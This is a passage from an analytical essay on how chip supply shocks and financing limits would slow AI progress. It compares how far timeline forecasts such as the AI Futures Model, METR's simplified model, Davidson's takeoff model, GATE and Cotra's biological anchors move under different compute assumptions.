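A supply shock would rarely remove nine tenths of a lab's chips. A more realistic case is that deliveries of new chips stop everywhere for two years while installed chips keep running until they fail. Losing Taiwan's factories would come close to causing this.

Most installed chips would be fairly new. Epoch AI finds that a generation of Nvidia chips tends to supply less than half of all installed Nvidia computing power about four years after its introduction, because the total has grown so fast. Epoch AI also finds that labs have stopped using recent chip designs for their largest models 2.3 to 4.5 years after release. But they stopped because better chips were available, which would not be true in this scenario.

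Estimates of how quickly chips fail vary widely.

- Oak Ridge's Titan supercomputer ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled section, over 95% of the chips survived three years, as Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reports. He also cites a statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business in February 2026 that it had never retired a server built on the A100, a chip from 2020.
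- Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s and logged the interruptions over 54 days. Tom's Hardware calculates that chip and memory failures at that rate would come to about 9% a year. Some of those interruptions probably needed only a restart, so fewer chips than that would be lost for good.
- IBM reported hardware failures of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, many of which needed repair by the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures. If a halt in deliveries also stopped spare parts, broken machines would stay broken.

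The next table shows the flow model's results at these rates, under the same assumptions as before. The last column gives a lab's progress over the two years, measured in months of progress on the old trend.

| What happens for two years | Compute at the end, relative to the start | Progress made |
|---|---|---|
| Growth continues | 16-fold | 24 months |
| Compute frozen | 100% | 11.8 months |
| No deliveries, 9% of chips fail a year | 83% | 11.2 months |
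| No deliveries, 2% fail a month without repair | 62% | 10.4 months |
| No deliveries, 5% fail a month without repair | 29% | 8.6 months |
| Compute cut tenfold at once | 10% | 2.4 months |

At Meta's failure rate, worn-out chips set the lab back less than a month over two years, while the lack of compute growth sets it back a year. Even at IBM's highest failure rate with no repairs, the result is closer to a freeze than to a tenfold cut, because the lab keeps most of its chips for most of the first year.

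Chips already sold but not yet running would soften the effect of a freeze or cut by continuing to come into service for some months. A leading lab could also rent chips from other users, so its own compute might keep growing after the world's had stopped. However, large training runs need spare machines to take over from failed ones, which leaves less capacity for useful work. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) used two and a half years of error records from one cluster to project that operators would need 5–20% spare capacity.

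The flow model treats all training as one continuous run, which makes a lab that is short of chips look better off than it would be. Some improvements, such as a new model architecture, require training to start from scratch. In the example, a new run takes about four months to match the effective compute of the best existing model if compute has just been frozen, and 2.9 years after a tenfold cut. These equal the times for a twofold rise in the earlier table, because building up one unit from zero takes as long as going from one to two. Restarting also takes longer as a halt goes on. After two years without deliveries, with 9% of chips failing each year, a new run would need about 17 months to catch up with the old model if no new chips arrived. The lab could shorten this by taking compute from experiments, but software progress would slow. It might also leave the better architecture unused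 until deliveries resumed.

The effect of resuming deliveries depends on why they stopped. If factories had closed, compute would grow only as fast as manufacturers could rebuild them. If a blockade or an export ban had held up finished chips, two years' worth could arrive together. If the lab had enough power and buildings to run them, its compute would rise from 0.83 to 16 times its old level, a nineteenfold increase.

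Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a similar danger in a proposed treaty that would pause software progress while compute kept growing. It cites an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so a nineteenfold jump would speed progress up about eightfold. Forethought adds that techniques already discovered but not yet used would add further progress once they were used. A lab short of chips would probably accumulate such techniques too, wherever its researchers could test them with little compute but lacked enough to train a large model with them.

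## Which published timeline forecasts depend on compute, and by how much?

Nearly every forecast of advanced AI depends on an assumption about compute, but few forecasters have published how their dates change when that assumption does. The best evidence often comes from forecasts that someone later revised using a new compute projection. Because the forecasts use different milestones, it is safer to compare how far their dates move than the dates themselves.

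### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released its model in December 2025. A user supplies two paths in advance, one for the leading AI company's compute and one for its human staff. The model then works out when AI will reach a series of milestones. After the Automated Coder, which could replace a company's software engineers, the main ones are:

- the Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make all the company's human researchers obsolete
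- Top-Expert-Dominating AI, at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks
- superintelligence, which would be twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional

A long comment under the announcement of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* sets out the equations. Progress runs in a loop.

1. Human engineers and AI agents share out the coding tasks. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so those that AI cannot do hold back the rest.
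2. Coding labour (L) and experiment compute (K) together determine how many useful experiments the company can run:

   experiments = [w × (K^0.65)^ρ + (1 − w) × (L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

   where w is the weight on compute.
3. The number of experiments, multiplied by research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), gives research effort. Research effort improves software through the ideas-production law.
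4. Better software multiplied by training compute gives effective compute, which determines how much coding AI can do and how good its taste is.

The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 represent diminishing returns. The value of ρ implies an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, so labour and compute are mild complements. With equal weights on labour and compute, halving experiment compute would cut the number of experiments by about a fifth. The company could make up the loss with 2.6 times as much coding labour. Ten times as much coding labour with the same compute would give it only 73% more experiments.

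The compute path already includes a slowdown because the forecasters expect limits on chips, investment, energy and hiring. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) approximates the path after 2030 with growth that falls steadily from twofold a year to 1.25-fold by 2058. Compute would then grow about 1.7-fold a year in 2040. At that pace, a tenfold increase would take a little over four years, compared with less than two and a half at the 2.6-fold annual growth that METR assumes until 2029.

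Published forecasts depend moderately on compute. With median settings, the model built for AI 2027 put a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the same group's newer model put it in December 2031. Slower growth in compute and staff accounts for about one of the five years. Counting experiment compute as an input to research accounts for another, because the old model treated software progress as depending only on labour. Assuming less help from AI before the milestone added two years, and new parameter estimates added one.

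Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the group's forecasters, give a second measure in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. At that pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in training compute and staff, it moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Neither comparison separates compute from staff, so both probably overstate the effect of compute alone.

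These shifts are small next to the effect of some other assumptions. The original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. METR found that one parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Daniel Kokotajlo's date moved five years later, to 2034, when he assumed that every doubling was equally hard.

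Deeper shocks have much larger effects. The forecaster who froze compute from the start of 2027 got a nine-year delay, from 2030 to 2039. In the model's published sensitivity analysis, a tenfold cut in experiment compute is one of several factors that could stretch the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence beyond six and a half years.

### How its dates have moved since

The group has moved its forecast dates earlier several times in 2026, and compute has played almost no part in those changes. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reasons were faster growth in time horizons and the quality of new coding agents.

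The AI Futures Project changed the model more substantially in August. It added two ways to locate the Automated Coder, one that extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding and one that extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. It kept the December compute path, although Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, had since become more optimistic about investment.

In the model's revenue method, revenue rises tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, so slower compute growth would reduce revenue by slowing capability growth. But the forecasters set the compute path by hand, so lower revenue never reduces compute, and the model can't capture a credit squeeze that reinforces itself.

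A simple version of the coding method has no compute term. Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI made coding twice as fast, that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up, and that the speed-up minus one was doubling every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes that quantity about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. If a shock halved the pace from the start, the doublings would take 42 months and the date would move to early 2030.

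METR's report on Anthropic then brought the dates forward again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

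Extending the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and other simple extrapolations gave dates from late 2027 to mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the full model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI gave a median of February 2027. The February date deserves the least weight because the model's probability of such a speed-up by November was below 4%, so the remaining runs are outliers. Requiring the runs to also match a smaller speed-up in May gave a later date.

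The group's forecasts now describe what would happen if companies went as fast as technically possible, so they leave out deliberate slowdowns. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* covers those separately, in a scenario where American and Chinese government action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

### A simpler model that leans harder on compute

METR's simplified model has eight parameters, while the AI Futures Model has 33. METR's model gives a median date of 2032 for AI being able to do 99% of AI research and development. It has no separate term for research taste, and in it AI never completely automates the last few tasks.

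METR varied the parameters and found that the most important were how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much extra effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. The split between labour and compute made little difference, because both grow quickly in every run. But METR kept the path of compute fixed throughout, so it did not measure how much the date depends on compute.

With each parameter at the middle of METR's range, the published equations give 99% automation in early 2033, close to METR's median. The table shows the results of changing only the compute path.

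| Compute from the start of 2027 | 99% automation arrives |
|---|---|
| METR's path | Early 2033 |
| No growth for two years, then METR's growth rates again | Around the start of 2036 |
| Growth halved throughout (1.6-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold at first) | Late 2038 |
| No further growth | After 2100 |

The two-year halt adds almost three years to the timeline, because the lab loses two years of rapid compute growth and has to make up for it later, when compute is growing more slowly. The permanent freeze is so damaging because automation alone does little to speed up research in this model. Going from 38% to 99% automation multiplies the human labour available for each remaining task about sixtyfold, but with a typical exponent of 0.21 on labour, research speeds up only 2.4-fold.

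That is probably too pessimistic about a freeze. METR chose conservative assumptions, and the AI Futures Model allows AI to improve research taste, which raises output without more chips. METR also wrote that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hit a wall or someone deliberately slowed it. Its example of a wall includes slower growth in compute and labour around 2030, so that claim would not cover a lasting compute shock.

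The proportional model of Whitfill and colleagues depends even more heavily on compute. It gave a four-year delay for month-long tasks under OpenAI's 2025 spending plans.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's model, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates how long it would take to go from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that training the second AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports a central estimate of about three years for the transition.

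In the earlier examples, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, fourfold from more compute and threefold from better methods. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase takes 3.7 years. If methods kept improving at the same rate but compute grew only twofold a year, it would take 5.1 years. If compute stopped growing, it would take 8.4 years. Davidson's model includes AI's help with research, which shortens all these times.

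In Davidson's model, spending speeds up once AI begins to automate a noticeable share of work, but Davidson sets the growth rates before and after that point. Modeling a lender's refusal to finance chips would therefore require changing those rates. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets users change them and includes what Epoch AI calls a superficial analysis of which parameters matter most.

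The original settings of Davidson's model gave AGI (AI that can do almost everything people can) in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, compute and methods both improved faster than those settings assumed, and updated inputs bring the date forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. That is a shift of roughly a decade, though no published figure shows how much of it came from compute. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's own summary, describes capability in the model as rising continuously with training compute and better algorithms, so an error in either input moves the date.

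### GATE and the $25 trillion investment

GATE, a model from Epoch AI, is the forecast in which spending responds most directly to expected returns. In the model, automation raises output, part of which can be reinvested in chips and research, and investors decide how much to spend based on the gains they expect. Under its median settings, AGI arrives in 2034.

On this reasoning, GATE concludes that the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 would have been $25 trillion. That would pay for more than 550 gigawatts at roughly $45 billion per gigawatt, the rate lenders advanced for Anthropic's chips and data centres. Van Nieuwerburgh expects about a third as much new capacity, 183 gigawatts, by 2032.

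Edelman and Ho, writing for Epoch AI itself, called the result dubious because they expect investors to pay for one expansion at a time. GATE also does not explicitly model the years needed to build chip plants and data centres one after another. In 2024 Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, less than a third of GATE's figure. Investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

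GATE is a poor tool for studying a financing shock because the investors in the model know what AI will be worth and act on it, whereas a credit squeeze happens when lenders are unsure or have reached their lending limits. Edelman and Ho thought that longer construction times would moderate GATE's economic predictions, but they gave no revised date for AGI.

### Biological anchors, and how their inputs turned out

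Many of these models build on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI, or transformative AI, means AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how much compute training such a system would take, using four biological comparisons: the computation done by evolution, the computation done by one human brain over a lifetime, the brain's processing power, and the information in the human genome. Cotra then estimated when someone could afford that much compute, given falling chip prices, rising budgets and better algorithms.

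In the model, there was a 46% chance that the necessary compute would be attainable by 2050. Cotra's overall median forecast was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in 2022.

In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) and 89 experts answered questions about existential risk. Some of the questions matched Cotra's inputs for chip prices, training budgets and algorithms. Rose Hadshar, working with the institute, put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model and left its biological estimates unchanged. The model then gave a 35% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100. If the chance rises evenly between those dates, it passes 50% in the late 2080s, about 35 years later than with Cotra's inputs.

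Some of the superforecasters' inputs were already wrong by 2023, even though they were made after Cotra's and for an earlier date. Spending on training has risen very quickly. Cotra guessed in 2020 that the largest unpublished training run had cost $2–8 million. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $480 million in total, if they took 9.6% of its roughly $5 billion of research compute spending. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found that the compute used in leading training runs grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024.

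Algorithms also improved faster than Cotra expected. Cotra started from evidence that the compute needed for image recognition halved about every 16 months, then assumed a longer halving time because a general system would be harder to improve. Estimates of threefold to sixfold algorithmic progress a year in language models imply a halving every five to eight months.

The superforecasters expected transformative AI even later than Cotra's model predicted with their inputs, so compute was not the only source of their scepticism. In a later survey, their median probability of economic growth above 15% a year by 2100, one possible sign of such AI, was still very low.

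### Forecasters who expect decades

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) relies heavily on compute for its median forecast of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, estimated that workers worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year for such work. Nvidia's revenue would reach that sum in seven or eight years if its growth continued at the same rate, but Erdil expects the rate to fall by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling took a year, seven doublings would then take 26 years, compared with seven years at a constant rate.

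Nvidia's revenue comes largely from other companies' spending on AI chips, so a compute shock would appear directly in the trend that Erdil extends. Erdil already assumes a long, gradual slowdown in the forecast.

A second argument is about inference compute. Erdil expects AI to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces, and estimates a brain at 10^15 operations a second, about the peak speed of one H100. On that estimate, the world's 20 million H100-equivalents match 20 million brains, and matching all eight billion people would take 400 times that stock. If the stock grew 2.6-fold a year from the end of 2025, it would reach that size in spring 2032. At 1.5-fold a year, it would do so in late 2040.

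Erdil's third reason is that software progress cannot outpace growth in compute for long, because research depends on experiments and many innovations work only at large scale. Erdil gave about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for a few months or more while compute no more than doubled.

Erdil observed that the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent, and that this figure had not risen since ChatGPT appeared. That has held up fairly well. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had about $30 billion of annualised revenue, or roughly $10,000 for each H100-equivalent they used. If their compute was still growing fourfold a year, the figure would have been about $14,000 by the end of August 2026. Revenue per chip has risen, but most of the revenue growth accompanied growth in chips, which suggests that a compute shortage would hurt sales as well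 as research.

The AI Futures Project extended a similar trend and reached a very different date. If AI companies' revenue kept growing 4.1-fold a year from $20 billion, it would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, by the end of 2031. If it only doubled each year, it would get there in 2038. These forecasts differ mainly over whether growth slows, which depends largely on how long investors keep paying for chips.

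Surveys also give late dates. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. These dates are people's judgments rather than model outputs, so nobody can rerun them with less compute.

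Survey wording can affect forecasts more than compute does. A 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. The two milestones are similar, but their medians are 69 years apart, which is more than any published compute test shifts a forecast date.

### The forecasts compared

The table gives published tests where they exist. Rows marked "own arithmetic" use the forecasters' equations or figures with a different compute path.

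| Forecast | Compute assumption | Change tested | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model | Fixed path that slows after about 2030 | Slower growth in compute and staff than in the group's earlier model | Superhuman coder about 1 year later |
| AI Futures Model | Same | Experiment compute counted as a research input | About 1 year later |
| AI Futures Model | Same | Freeze from the start of 2027 (a forecaster's run) | Automated Coder: 2030 to 2039 |
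| Lifland and Kokotajlo, AI 2027 at 65% pace | Steady pace | Slower growth in compute and staff | Start of takeoff: late 2027 to mid-2028 |
| METR's simpler model | 2.6-fold a year to 2029, then slower | None published; growth halved from 2027 (own arithmetic) | 99% automation: early 2033 to late 2038 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Research compute drives all progress | OpenAI's 2025 spending plans | Month-long tasks: 2029 to 2033 |
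| Davidson | Spending accelerates on a set schedule | Faster compute and methods than first assumed | AGI: 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| GATE | Investors choose the most profitable spending | Longer construction times, discussed without a new date | None given for AGI in 2034 |
| Biological anchors | Chip prices and budgets set by hand | Superforecasters' inputs | 50% chance: early 2050s to late 2080s |
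| Erdil | Spending on chips grows ever more slowly | None published; stock grows 1.5-fold instead of 2.6-fold (own arithmetic) | Compute matches all human brains: 2032 to 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | None stated in the median | No model to rerun | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 |

The published tests for the AI Futures Model show small timeline shifts mainly because they assume mild shocks. Each test compares two paths in which compute keeps growing, and none represents a credit squeeze or a war over Taiwan. Timelines shift more under deeper shocks, or in models where most progress comes from chips.

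AI 2027 assumed that, up to December 2027, global compute would grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share 1.5-fold. *Comments on AI 2027*, a critique on LessWrong, objected to the forecast's assumption that compute and algorithms would keep growing exponentially after 2028 at half the earlier rate. The objection matters little unless the milestones arrive after 2027, in which case it matters a great deal.

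### Why early dates barely move

The earlier delay formula explains much of the difference, because it counts only the progress still to come when the shock arrives. If a shock halved the pace from the start of 2028, a milestone due in September 2027 would arrive on time, one due in mid-2028 would be six months late, and one due in 2047 would be 19 years late. Lead times further protect early milestones, because lenders who pull back in 2027 mostly affect data centres due to open a year or more later.

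The source of progress also matters. In most runs of the AI Futures Model, most progress towards AGI comes from software, and the fastest runs reach AGI because AI improves its own research. In the biological anchors model, a lab must wait until it can afford an enormous training run, so slower growth in budgets or chip performance directly delays the forecast date.

Later forecast dates also fall in a period of slower compute growth, even without a shock. METR's Thomas Kwa noticed that making time horizons harder to extend in the AI Futures Model also lengthened the later stretch, from Automated Coder to superintelligence, from 2.7 years to more than four. Someone replying on the model's behalf suggested that compute was growing more slowly by then, and tested this by delaying the Automated Coder to about 2040 in two different ways. Both runs reached superintelligence four years and two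 months after that. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, since the settings can also change how quickly AI takes over coding.

Some compute shocks would delay even milestones that are forecast to arrive soon. If a Superhuman AI Researcher is nine months away and a lab loses enough compute today to halve its pace, the wait doubles to 18 months, although the nine-month delay is small in absolute terms.

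A later shock can stretch the far end of a forecast's range without moving its median. In August, Halstead gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. A shock in 2030 would not affect the 60% chance of arrival before then, but it would delay most of the remaining outcomes. The AI Futures Project gives slower growth in compute and staff as one reason its range extends so late. In December 2025, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was 2032, but his 90th percentile was 2085.

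The November forecasts depend heavily on METR's tentative view that AI assistance explains most of Anthropic's speed-up. If much of that speed-up came from large-scale reinforcement learning instead, the milestones could fall in the 2030s, and lending decisions made in 2027 and 2028 would affect when they arrive.
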